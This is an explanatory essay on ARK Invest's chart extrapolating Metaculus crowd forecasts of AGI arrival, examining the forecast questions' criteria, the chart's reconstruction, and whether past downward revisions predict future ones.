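# ARK Invest's extrapolation of Metaculus forecasts to date the arrival of AGI

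## What Metaculus asked about AGI, and why ARK used the answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, human-level ability, rather than one built for a single job. People disagree about what would count as AGI and when it will come. The US investment firm ARK Invest tried to estimate the date from how forecasts had changed. A chart in its annual research report, *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), shows how long users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected to wait for AGI, which had fallen from 80 years to 8. ARK extended the curve in two ways, first by assuming that the latest forecast is right, and then by assuming that forecasters will keep predicting too late a date by about as much as before. The second assumption brings AGI much closer.

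The forecasters behind that curve were predicting something narrower than AGI in the loose sense above. Metaculus had asked them when a single AI system would be able to pass every test on a short list.

### How Metaculus makes a crowd forecast

Anyone can register on Metaculus and predict future events. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started the site. Unlike in a prediction market, users stake no money. Metaculus scores each prediction once the outcome is known and ranks users by their scores.

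Metaculus users answer a question about a date by drawing a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus pools each user's latest curve, giving newer curves more weight. When the curves are ordered from oldest to newest, the nth curve gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,800 curves, roughly the number of people who have answered the AGI questions, the newest 57 or so would carry half of the total weight. The crowd's forecast can therefore move a long way in a short time even if most users don't update their curves.

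By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast if the user has not renewed it within a tenth of the question's lifetime. This hardly matters for the main AGI question, which stays open until December 2199, because a tenth of its lifetime is about 18 years.

The median of the pooled curve is the date by which the crowd gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The interquartile range runs from the date with a 25% chance to the date with a 75% chance. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed a median of 4 April 2030 and an interquartile range from 10 October 2026 to 18 April 2038. The crowd therefore gave a 25% chance to dates after April 2038, including 1.7% to dates beyond 2199. The range extends three and a half years before the median and eight years after it. A headline like "AGI in 2030" or a single number of years remaining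 omits this uncertainty.

Metaculus reports in *Less Noise, More Truth* that events its crowd rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and that the crowd forecast beat more than 97% of entrants in a large annual tournament in both 2023 and 2024. This is a good record, but it covers only resolved questions. Neither AGI question had resolved when ARK drew its chart, so nobody could yet score those forecasts. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours also cautions in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that skill at predicting near-term events may not carry over to a distant and novel one, and that people who forecast AGI on Metaculus seem to be unusually interested in AI.

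### The weak question and the strong question

ARK took its benchmark from a Metaculus question about a "general" AI system, but it derived some of its estimates from forecasts on an easier question about a "weakly general" system.

The weak question is the older of the two. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early wording, with four criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

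- The system can reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a long-running contest of this sort.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which the reader must work out what an ambiguous word refers to.
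- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions exam, working only from images of the pages. In the early wording, its training data could include fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus later dropped that limit.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and controls alone, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

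These are mostly exam-like tasks with a known format. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the conversation test is the hardest of them, because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to make the machine fail. The organisers no longer run the prize, so whoever resolves the question has to decide what performance would have won it.

The strong question opened on 23 August 2020. Its author, Matthew Barnett, set a higher bar, which at least some humans could clear. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, preserves these criteria:

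- The system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. "Adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and to unmask the machine. One well-designed demonstration is enough.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. Again, one demonstration is enough.
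- It averages at least 90% on a large question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject. The dataset, known as MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only the one answer it submits for each problem. A system that generates many attempts and has someone pick out the best gets no credit for that.

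Both questions require a single "unified" system to complete all the tasks. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for instance, or name the parts it is handling while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of separate specialised programs grouped under one name.

The question can resolve even if nobody sees a system pass all four strong tests. The developers can credibly state that their system could pass, or the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. ARK's summary under the chart mentions the conversation, the question-answering and the car but leaves out the programming test.

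### Does the strong question measure AGI?

An AI system could meet the criteria of the strong question and might still be unable to do an accountant's job at a mid-sized company. To meet them, it would have to chat convincingly for two hours, pass the exam questions and programming problems, and direct a pair of robot hands to assemble the Ferrari kit. The accountant's work runs over weeks and includes chasing a missing invoice, remembering what the auditor objected to last quarter, and learning the quirks of undocumented software. None of the four tests covers this kind of work directly, and a system that failed at it would fail at most other jobs for much the same reason.

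A system with no robotic skill might do the work of accountants, lawyers, programmers and purchasing managers well. It would probably change the economy far more than a system that could assemble a model car but not do this office work. But the Metaculus question would stay open as long as the system could not fit small parts onto a model Ferrari.

80,000 Hours argues that the definition is too strict, because robotics lags behind other parts of AI, and also too lax, because it includes no long-running work and no new scientific insight. On this view, the strong question does not measure AGI as people commonly mean it, and adding or subtracting a few years would not simply correct the forecast, because the errors run in opposite directions. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put 76% on the criteria being too weak, but this is weak evidence because only a handful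 of people took part and the market's author decides the outcome.

In a comment on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, an essay calling for standard and testable definitions, Barnett also called the wording out of date and proposed a new question based on a stricter Turing test. The judges and human participants must all be experts on how current AI fails. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. This is much harder than the original conversation test, but it still doesn't show whether a system can do a job.

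The original criteria arguably demand more than they appear to. A single system that can do four such different things could probably do many others, and a clever judge with two hours can try almost anything, including teaching the machine a new game and watching it learn. The rigor of this questioning depends on the judges, since a weak panel would let a glib chatbot through. Skilled judges might also identify an otherwise capable system as a machine by asking for something its developer had trained it to refuse.

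A better reason to use the question is that people can check whether its criteria have been met, and the criteria stay roughly the same from year to year. If Metaculus had asked only when AGI would arrive, an earlier forecast could mean that users expected faster progress, or only that they had begun to use "AGI" for something easier. With written criteria, forecasts from 2021 and 2024 concern nearly the same event, so the difference between them shows a real change in expectations. ARK's argument depends on that change. An imperfect but stable definition is more useful for measuring it than a better one that varies from forecaster to forecaster. However, the date ARK extrapolates is only as meaningful as the criteria.

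The question's criteria have changed since it opened. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020, after the question had opened, and APPS came out in 2021, so the earliest forecasters can't have seen the present text. A copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that by March 2026 Metaculus had also removed the 75% minimum for each subject and kept only the 90% average. Metaculus's policy is to weigh fairness to existing forecasters before it edits an open question, and it prefers to make changes early. Dropping the subject minimum probably moved the forecast very little, because the car and conversation requirements look harder to meet. The early wording is a bigger concern, because the steepest part of ARK's curve starts in that period. It is also unclear how many users read the criteria closely, and anyone who answered from the title alone was forecasting their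 own idea of AGI.

### ARK and its growth thesis

ARK manages investment funds that focus on what it calls disruptive innovation. Its *Big Ideas* reports describe the technologies it expects to matter most. The Metaculus chart appears in a 2024 chapter that ARK credits to Brett Winton, its chief futurist. The chapter is about convergence, ARK's term for technologies speeding one another up. ARK Invest's *Platforms Of Innovation* lists five groups of these technologies: AI, robotics, energy storage, public blockchains and multiomic sequencing (reading DNA and other biological molecules at scale). The firm compares their combined effect to that of electricity, the telephone and the internal combustion engine.

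ARK derives a forecast for the whole world economy from this. Winton (2026) restated the forecast in *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, saying that real growth (growth after inflation) should average more than 7% a year over the second half of the decade, compared with roughly 3% over the previous 125 years. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in about 10 years at 7%.

Winton gives several ways this could happen. Companies spend idle cash on data centres, robots and vehicles, which earn more than the cash did. People buy services to replace work they now do for themselves without pay, and use the freed time for paid work or paid entertainment.

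Winton uses a household robot as an example. An average US homeowner pays about $2,600 a year to cleaners, electricians and similar workers. With a humanoid robot, Winton estimates, the household would contribute about $60,000 a year to gross domestic product (GDP). Of this, $20,000 is the yearly cost of the machine, $3,600 its electricity and upkeep, $30,000 the value of the owner's freed time, and $7,000 the value of chores that nobody would otherwise have done. The last two amounts enter measured GDP only if somebody pays for them, so the total looks high. Winton expects that robots in 80% of homes within five years could alone raise GDP growth from 2–3% a year to 5–6%.

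AI drives all of this in ARK's account, and ARK uses the Metaculus chart to support the timing. If general AI is coming sooner than even attentive forecasters thought, growth of 7% within the decade looks less far-fetched. ARK also has a commercial interest in the thesis, since it earns fees on funds that hold companies in these industries.

The growth thesis also affects how much the dispute over the criteria matters. The model car test suits ARK rather well because so much of the growth it expects comes from machines that handle physical things, though the test seems irrelevant to someone interested in office work. The lack of a test of sustained work is a more serious problem for ARK. GDP rises when machines do jobs day after day at a reasonable cost, but a system could resolve the strong question with one good conversation, one finished model car and two high exam scores.

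## How ARK's chart turns past revisions into an arrival date

The chart, titled "AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated", is on page 10 of *Big Ideas 2024*, which ARK published on 31 January 2024 using Metaculus data as of 3 January. The horizontal axis runs from 2019 to 2030. The vertical axis shows how many years the crowd expected to wait for a general AI system. It uses a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100, so the distance from 100 years to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 1.

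ARK Invest labels five values: an average of 80 years before GPT-3, then 50, 34, 18 and 8. It also marks OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-3, Google's demonstration of the conversational model LaMDA 2, the public launch of ChatGPT, and the launch of GPT-4. Two projected lines then continue the curve, one labelled "If forecast is well-tuned" and the other "If forecast error continues".

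The values are undated, so a reader has to match them to the releases. The obvious matching puts 50 years at GPT-3 in mid-2020, 34 at LaMDA 2 in May 2022, 18 at ChatGPT in November 2022, and 8 at the end of the data in January 2024. Other records support most of this matching. 80,000 Hours also gives a median of 50 years for 2020. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, gives the strong question's median as 2040 on 31 October 2022, which was 18 years away, a month before ChatGPT's release. The 8 probably doesn't belong to GPT-4's launch in March 2023, because ten days after that launch *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a post by Chris_Leong (2023) on the discussion forum LessWrong, still put the wait at about 10 years.

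The 34-year figure is harder to date. One commenter under that post, gwern, saw the forecast date drift later through 2021 and then start moving sharply earlier around December. If gwern is right, the crowd began its big revision months before Google showed LaMDA 2, and its forecast may have already fallen below 34 years by May. Gwern couldn't name a pivotal AI result from December 2021, since the obvious candidates came out in February 2022 or later. Another commenter, dsj, thought the data too noisy to date the break to a month. Salis's *AGI forecasts drop from 80 years to under 10 years since 2019*, an undated article on what looks like the same chart, treats each revision as the result of a specific product release, although the chart only shows the two side by side.

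The logarithmic axis also makes the last drop in the curve look the largest, although it is the smallest in years. The four drops between labelled values are 30, 16, 16 and 10 years, or 38, 32, 47 and 56 percent, and a logarithmic axis shows the percentage changes. Someone who extends the curve by eye will get a much more dramatic result from ARK's chart than from the same data on a linear axis.

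### Where the 80 years comes from

The axis starts in 2019, before either Metaculus question existed. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in the late spring of 2020, a few months before the strong question opened, so that question cannot have a "pre GPT-3" forecast.

The 80 years must therefore be one of the estimates, shown as green lines on the chart, that ARK derived from the weak question. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the expected date had come forward by about 25 years since early 2020, which implies that the forecast at the time was roughly 2051, or 31 years away. ARK's note doesn't explain how it converted a wait of about 31 years into one of 80.

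Different ways of doing such a conversion give very different results. In March 2023, by Chris_Leong's figures, the crowd expected the weak system in a little over 2 years and the strong one in about 10. If the gap between them is always 8 years, a 31-year forecast for the weak system becomes 39 years for the strong one. If the ratio stays fixed instead, at between four and five, it becomes 124 to 155 years. A third Metaculus forecast implies a lower figure than either. Christopher King, commenting on the same post, noticed that the crowd expected only 42.6 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Superintelligence should not arrive before the strong system does, so on that forecast the gap is at most about three and a half years and the 31 years become 35 at most. King argued that the crowd's forecasts contradicted one another. Another commenter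 attributed this to different criteria, but King replied that the criteria still implied the same ordering.

So 80 is one defensible number among many, but it is the one people remember. *The Coming Bitcoin Surge w/ Cathie Wood* (2024), a set of notes on a podcast interview with ARK's chief executive, lists among its notable claims that AGI predictions shrank from 80 years to 8 between 2019 and 2024, a tenfold fall. Starting from the 2020 figure of 50 years, the fall is about sixfold, which is still very large and doesn't depend on an unexplained conversion.

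### What ARK means by forecast error

The error in a forecast of when something will happen is normally the time between the predicted date and the actual date. ARK cannot mean this, because neither question had resolved by January 2024.

ARK instead compares old forecasts with newer ones. In June 2020 the crowd expected to wait 50 years, until 2070. If that forecast had not changed, the expected wait about 3.6 years later would have been 46.4 years, but the crowd then expected to wait only 8. The difference of 38.4 years is the "error" in the 2020 forecast, if the 2024 forecast is correct. By the same arithmetic, the 18-year forecast of November 2022 was about 9 years too long.

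ARK's term "error" fits only if the later forecast was more accurate than the earlier one. Suppose the first system to meet the strong criteria appears in 2060. The forecast made in 2020 would then have been 10 years too late, and the forecast made in 2024, which pointed to 2032, would have been 28 years too early. The forecast ARK calls an error would have been the better one. "Revision" would be a more accurate word, since it leaves open whether the change was an improvement.

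To draw the error-continues line, ARK measures past errors against the latest forecast and then assumes that the latest forecast is also too late. These assumptions are compatible, but if the latest forecast is too late, the measured errors are too small. If AGI arrives in 2028, for example, the 2020 forecast was 42 years too late.

### Reconstructing the two lines

ARK prints no formula for either line and no arrival date beside them, so readers have to work out the dates from the labelled values and an assumption about the shape of the curve.

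The well-tuned line assumes the forecast of 8 years is right, so 7 years remain in January 2025, 6 in January 2026, and none in January 2032. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the line can't show AGI arriving, but it reaches one year remaining in January 2031. Salis describes this line as flattening out, which is true only at the beginning, where the fall from 8 years to 7 is an eighth and much gentler than the curve before it. After that the line gets steeper on ARK's axis, because each year removes a larger share of the time remaining, reaching a half when 2 years fall to 1.

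The error-continues line requires an assumption about what continues. One possibility is that the wait keeps shrinking by a fixed number of years each year. It fell from 50 years in June 2020 to 8 in January 2024, a drop of 42 years in about 3.6, or 11.7 years per year. One of those 11.7 years is the passage of time, and the other 10.7 are revision. At that pace, the remaining wait would reach zero in about eight months, around September 2024.

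The other possibility is that the wait shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. It fell by a factor of 6.25 over the same period, or 40% a year, so the wait *t* years after January 2024 is 8 × e^(−0.51*t*) years. This exponential curve never reaches zero, but it falls to one year in early 2028. ARK probably had something like it in mind, because an exponential decline is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and most people would draw a straight line.

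Both results also depend on where the measurement starts. The table repeats the two calculations from each labelled value and from the 10-year value that Chris_Leong recorded just after GPT-4. Every calculation ends at 8 years in January 2024.

| Starting point | Straight line reaches zero | Exponential: fall per year | Exponential reaches one year left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years, about March 2020 (derived) | June 2024 | 46% | June 2027 |
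| 50 years, June 2020 | September 2024 | 40% | early 2028 |
| 34 years, May 2022 | July 2024 | 58% | May 2026 |
| 18 years, November 2022 | November 2024 | 52% | October 2026 |
| about 10 years, March 2023 | February 2027 | 25% | April 2031 |

Depending on the row, the exponential gives dates from May 2026 to April 2031, and ARK's method gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The last row is rough because it rests on a rounded figure and only nine months of data. But it covers the most recent period before ARK drew the chart, and it reaches one year remaining slightly later than the well-tuned line. The date in the 34-year row is doubtful. If the crowd's expected wait was 34 years in January 2022 rather than in May, the result moves from May to November 2026.

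The exponential also behaves strangely near the end, because a fixed percentage decline removes less time as the wait gets shorter. With 8 years left, a decline at the rate measured from June 2020 takes about four years off the wait per year, so the expected date moves earlier. Once fewer than two years remain, it takes off less than one year per year, and the expected date starts to move later. On this path the crowd's date would come forward from 2032 to about September 2028, then move back to early 2029 by the time one year remains. The extrapolation assumes that forecasters keep making the same mistake of being too pessimistic about AI, yet on this curve they would end up being too optimistic. Early 2028 is therefore when the crowd would expect AGI within a year, not when AGI would arrive, and the curve doesn't really give an arrival date.

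### The 2022 version

ARK was making a version of this argument in May 2022, well before *Big Ideas 2024*. The Deep Dive's *Another Wrong Call in the Making* (2022) reports that Winton posted on Twitter that month about the decline in the estimated time to AGI, and that Wood replied that breakthroughs could come "within 6-12 years", which means between 2028 and 2034. *ARK’s Cathie Wood Sees 50% GDP Increase Over Next Decade*, written before full-year car sales for 2022 were published, reports that Wood gave the same range and said the estimate had been 30 to 50 years before certain models from OpenAI and Google came out.

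The source of Wood's 6 to 12 years is unclear. That October, the crowd's median forecast on the strong question was still 18 years away, beyond even the long end of her range. Wood may have been extrapolating already, or using the weak question, on which the crowd expected a much shorter wait.

ARK's later chart lets us calculate what the exponential method would have given in May 2022, when the two available values were 50 years and 34. The fall between them is about 18% a year, and at that rate one year would remain in 2040. In January 2024, the same calculation from the same starting point gives early 2028. The extrapolation is itself a forecast, and it moved by 12 years when the crowd revised its estimate again. A straight line through 50 and 34 would have reached zero in mid-2026, and by January 2024 that date had moved to September 2024.

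### Other people's lines

Return's *When will a human level AI be built?* (2022), a magazine essay from that autumn, used the same reasoning less formally. The Metaculus forecast for a "digital-only" general AI was 2028 and had been getting earlier, and the essay extended the trend until it "reaches 2025 by 2025". It calls this method "looking at Metaculus trends and squinting". Unlike ARK's chart, the essay gives a reason for the error to continue, which is that the average Metaculus user pays less attention to AI than its author does and so forecasts too cautiously.

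The most explicit calculation is by Gabe M, in the comments under Chris_Leong's March 2023 post. Gabe M plotted each forecast on the strong question against the day the crowd made it, fitted a straight line, and looked for the point where the predicted date equals the current date, leaving zero years remaining. The predicted date was getting earlier by 5.5 years per year, and the fitted line reached that point on 9 October 2025. An earlier download of the data had given a rate of 6.5 years per year and an arrival date about four months sooner.

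Gwern then pointed out that the plot looked like an upside-down V and suggested fitting the rise and the fall separately. Gabe M refitted the line using only forecasts from 2022 onward. This steepened the slope from 5.5 to 16 years per year and moved the projected arrival of AGI nearly two years earlier, to October 31, 2023. That date passed about two months before ARK's data cut-off, when Metaculus forecasters still expected AGI to be 8 years away.

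Dsj replied that the choice of model "can sometimes preordain the conclusion", and proposed a different reading of the same points, in which the crowd made one very steep revision in early 2022 and the forecast had since been roughly flat, or perhaps falling slowly with a lot of noise. Later forecasts fit this fairly well. Between March 2023 and January 2024 the forecast wait fell from about 10 years to 8, but 0.8 years of that was just time passing. The crowd had brought its date forward by only about a year, after earlier cutting decades off it. If the big drop was a single change of mind, there is very little continuing error to project, and ARK's second line ends up close to its first.

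## Whether a falling crowd forecast predicts its next fall

Dsj's objection depends on the shape of the curve, but a more general objection to the error-continues line would apply even if the forecast had moved earlier smoothly for years. Forecasters who notice that their date keeps getting earlier can correct for that trend today. A good forecast already includes every revision people can foresee, so its past drift shouldn't help predict its next move.

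The writers who developed this argument weren't discussing ARK's chart, but it applies to any forecast that people revise.

### Why a good forecast has no expected drift

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, explains the rule behind the objection. Before you look at a piece of evidence, the average of the probabilities you might hold afterwards must equal the probability you hold now. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, derives this from the law of total probability. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "AGI arrives by 2032", and let E be some evidence, such as an impressive new model next year. Either E turns up or it doesn't, so:

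P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of tomorrow's two possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster gives the impressive model a 75% chance of appearing. If it appears, they will put 60% on AGI by 2032, and otherwise 20%. Their probability today has to be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, which is 50%. A forecaster who accepts all those numbers but says 40% today has made an arithmetic mistake, and should go to 50% now instead of waiting to see whether the model appears.

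For a rational forecaster, the expected date of AGI, meaning the probability-weighted average of all the possible dates, is a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its current value. Since the forecaster can't expect the date to move, the expected wait should fall by one year per year, as it does on ARK's well-tuned line.

The mathematics applies only to someone who reasons correctly from all the evidence they have. Metaculus users can see how their forecast has moved, but whether they use that evidence correctly is an empirical question.

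### Why the median can drift anyway

The rule applies to probabilities and averages, but ARK's chart plots medians, which can drift predictably even if the forecaster makes no mistake.

Suppose a forecaster puts 40% on AGI in 2030 and 60% on AGI in 2070, so the median is 2070. Tomorrow's news is equally likely to raise the probability of 2030 to 60% or cut it to 20%. The expected probability tomorrow is therefore still 40%, and the expected mean date is still 2054. But the median will be 2030 after the first kind of news and 2070 after the second, so the forecaster should expect it to fall overnight by 20 years on average, to 2050.

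The drift can go in either direction, so it doesn't by itself support ARK's extrapolation. Suppose a forecaster puts 60% on 2030 and 40% on 2070, and news is equally likely to move the 2030 figure to 80% or 40%. The median will then either stay at 2030 or jump to 2070, an expected rise of 20 years. Once the truth is known, the median will equal the actual date, and the probability-weighted average of the possible dates is today's mean, so a rational forecaster's median should, on average, end up at today's mean.

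Metaculus's probability curve has a long tail of late dates, so its mean is later than its median. In the February 2025 figures, the median was April 2030. Even if we place the crowd's probability as early as those figures allow, the mean was at least two years later. A rational crowd with that curve should expect its median to move later on average.

The passage of time also pushes the date later. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day and forecasting whether a zero will come up within ten days. The forecast starts at about 65% and, if no zero appears, falls every day until it reaches 0%, even though nobody has made an error.

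A forecast of AGI works similarly. In February 2025, the crowd gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026. If that month came without AGI or any other relevant news, the new median would be the date by which the old forecast gave AGI a 62.5% chance of arriving, probably 2033 or 2034. The median wait would have grown from about five years to about seven, without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI. ARK's well-tuned line is therefore too steep for a crowd that is still waiting, because it is based on an average that includes the cases in which AGI arrives early.

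### A run of falls can be rational

Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that the rule fixes only the average of the possible revisions. Suppose the expected date is 2032, and next year it has a two-thirds chance of becoming 2029 and a one-third chance of becoming 2038. The average is still 2032, but the forecast will usually move earlier. It could do so several years in a row if the rarer, larger delays don't occur. Lewis thinks such lopsided odds are common in questions about when something will happen, since an event can be delayed almost indefinitely but can't happen before now. On this view, steady movement in one direction is poor evidence that a forecaster is irrational.

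*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves a stronger result. For any sequence of expected values, however wild, there is some situation in which a perfectly rational forecaster would be very likely to produce it. An expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times looks absurd if the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, but it can be quite ordinary if the outcomes include enormous positive and negative numbers that rarely occur. To call a revision too large, we need to know how uncertain the forecaster was beforehand, which ARK's chart doesn't show because it plots one number per date without the spread.

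The sample is also small, with only four falls between the curve's labelled values. If a rise and a fall were equally likely each time, four falls in a row would happen one time in 16, and people probably chose to chart this forecast because it had fallen so far. The falls weren't independent either. The releases marked on the chart are all large language models, so the crowd may have been learning the same thing each time, that bigger models of this kind keep getting more capable, which won't surprise forecasters once they expect it.

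### Evidence that forecasters react too slowly

ARK's extrapolation doesn't require the crowd to be rational, however. If forecasters underreact to new evidence, revising their forecasts less than they should, then one revision predicts another in the same direction.

Economic forecasts seem to keep moving in the direction of their earlier revisions. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. If forecasters had used all the information available to them, each revision would have been uncorrelated with earlier revisions. In 50 of 51 tests the correlation was positive. This is the best general evidence I would expect ARK to cite.

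ARK's second line requires more than a positive correlation between successive revisions. If each revision is on average half the size of the one before, all future revisions add up to only the size of the most recent one. In the nine months before ARK's data ended, the crowd brought its date forward by about a year. Another year would move the forecast for AGI from 2032 to 2031, whereas the exponential curve fitted from 2020 moves it forward by more than three years.

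Forecasts by AI researchers provide evidence closer to the subject. 80,000 Hours describes a survey that asked thousands of them when AI would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than people. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median answer came forward by 13 years, to 2047. That forecast, like the ones on ARK's chart, can't yet be checked against the outcome, but another in the survey can. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027, and a year later they said 2025. AI could arguably do it in 2023, and definitely by 2024. The researchers had revised their forecast in the right direction but not far enough, which is what ARK's argument requires.

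But it is one task from a long list, and the researchers' answers depended heavily on wording. When the survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. The wording made a bigger difference than a year of news that included ChatGPT.

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, may have been slow too. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* covers a four-month tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, 20 years later than Metaculus's date for the strong question, even though their criteria were somewhat easier. 80,000 Hours notes that some of their predictions about growth in the computing power used to train AI have already proved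 wrong. This doesn't show that Metaculus was slow as well, and some participants in the tournament argued that it made the opposite error and was too optimistic about AI.

### Evidence that they don't

Augenblick and Rabin also looked for underreaction directly, using yes-or-no questions, whose outcomes have a fixed scale. If a rational forecaster starts at probability *p* and eventually learns the answer, the squared changes in probability should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a forecaster who starts at 50%. A lower average suggests underreaction, and a higher one suggests that the forecaster overreacts or forgets earlier evidence.

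By this test, the forecasts of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 moved about 20% too much. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount. Neither result suggests that forecasters are generally too slow to update, though a sports match has little in common with a technology that may be decades away.

The blogger Scott Alexander noticed a Metaculus forecast falling almost every day and suggested that old predictions were holding back the average. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on the site to see whether a rise one day predicted another rise the next. In general, a rise predicted a small fall, probably because small crowds are noisy. The questions with the most predictions showed some momentum, with a correlation of roughly 0.1 from one day to the next, but it disappeared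 over two days.

That eases the concern about old predictions lingering in the average, but ARK's argument concerns errors that last for years. A crowd could respond promptly to each day's news and still misjudge how fast AI will improve. Heavy revision also doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that forecasts were less accurate on questions where the crowd had revised more. This may be because harder questions attract more revision, but the result is still a reason not to assume that each new forecast corrects the last.

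The evidence, mainly the surveys of AI researchers, gives some support to moving the January 2024 forecast a little earlier. It does not support any particular rate of future revision, which is all that ARK's line represents.

### The dispute over Gato

In the spring of 2022, people argued publicly about whether Metaculus was too slow to update its AGI forecasts. The crowd had brought its date for weakly general AI forward by years, partly in response to Gato, a single neural network from DeepMind that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered whether Metaculus would do better if it forecast what its own forecast would be in three years. He also said the news hadn't changed his own view.

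Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky was taking credit for a record he didn't have. To earn such credit, a forecaster has to publish enough predictions in advance, with probabilities and clear criteria, to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had avoided naming years or probabilities, so nobody could compare his accuracy with the crowd's.

In the comments under Jotto999's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that Yudkowsky had barely any track record but thought he was right about Gato. Kokotajlo argued that the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier because DeepMind had combined components published over the previous few years. He still thought it reasonable for people unfamiliar with AI research to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

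David Johnston, one of the question's forecasters, moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026 after the news. He explained that he had doubted anyone would bother to build one system that could handle both language and games, even once the technology allowed it, and Gato removed that doubt. If other forecasters reasoned as he did, they had learned something they couldn't have learned from the published components, and they had no reason to expect a similar revision the following year.

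Another commenter accepted that Metaculus's median would drift predictably, because its users are unpaid and have thousands of questions to follow, but argued that spotting the drift on one question doesn't make someone a better forecaster. To show how little such predictions prove, the commenter gave an 80% chance that the forecast date for general AI would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later.

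The crowd's forecast date for AGI moved both later and earlier within months. It was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and later March 2038. ARK's labels for that year show the wait falling from 34 years to 18, but in between it dropped to about 14 and rose to about 21. Someone who extrapolated from the July low would have missed the seven-year rise that followed.

### When to move early

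Yudkowsky's complaint is still good advice for a forecaster who can foresee a revision. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applies it to his own estimates. He had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These estimates imply a risk of only about 8% if such AI is built. When he imagined facing such a system, he expected to be much more worried, so he concluded that his 5% was already too low.

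The same method works for dates. Suppose that in January 2024 you gave a 70% chance to another advance as big as GPT-4 within a year, and that you would expect AGI in 2029 if the advance happened and in 2036 if it didn't. Your expected date in January 2024 should then be about 2031. That is earlier than the crowd's 2032, but 2029 would be justified only after the advance had happened. ARK's extrapolation includes no estimate of what news will arrive or how much that news should change anyone's mind.

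Carlsmith also argues that a rational forecaster should never see more than a 50% chance that their probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold, because the average of their future probabilities would then exceed their present one. In June 2020, a forecaster with a median wait of 50 years, who gave AGI the same chance of arriving each year if it hadn't already, would have put the chance of AGI by January 2032 at about 15%. In January 2024, the crowd gave a 50% chance of AGI by that date, more than three times as much. A rational forecaster could make an upward revision that large up to 30% of the time. The crowd's revision was therefore surprising, but not surprising enough to prove a lasting flaw in how the crowd forecasts.

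Carlsmith adds that people who can predict a change in their beliefs should not always make that change now. People with a fear of flying know that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to think so now. Someone who expects the Metaculus date to jump earlier at the next big release should move their own date now only if they expect the jump to be justified, and not if they expect the crowd to overreact to an impressive demonstration.

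## How the forecast moved after ARK's chart

ARK's data end in January 2024, when Metaculus forecasters expected a system to meet the strong criteria in about January 2032. Eleven months later, the Metaculus median was 1 January 2032, so the expected wait had shortened only by the time that had passed, as it does on ARK's well-tuned line. The median then moved earlier by almost two years, later by more than three years, and earlier again to 2030.

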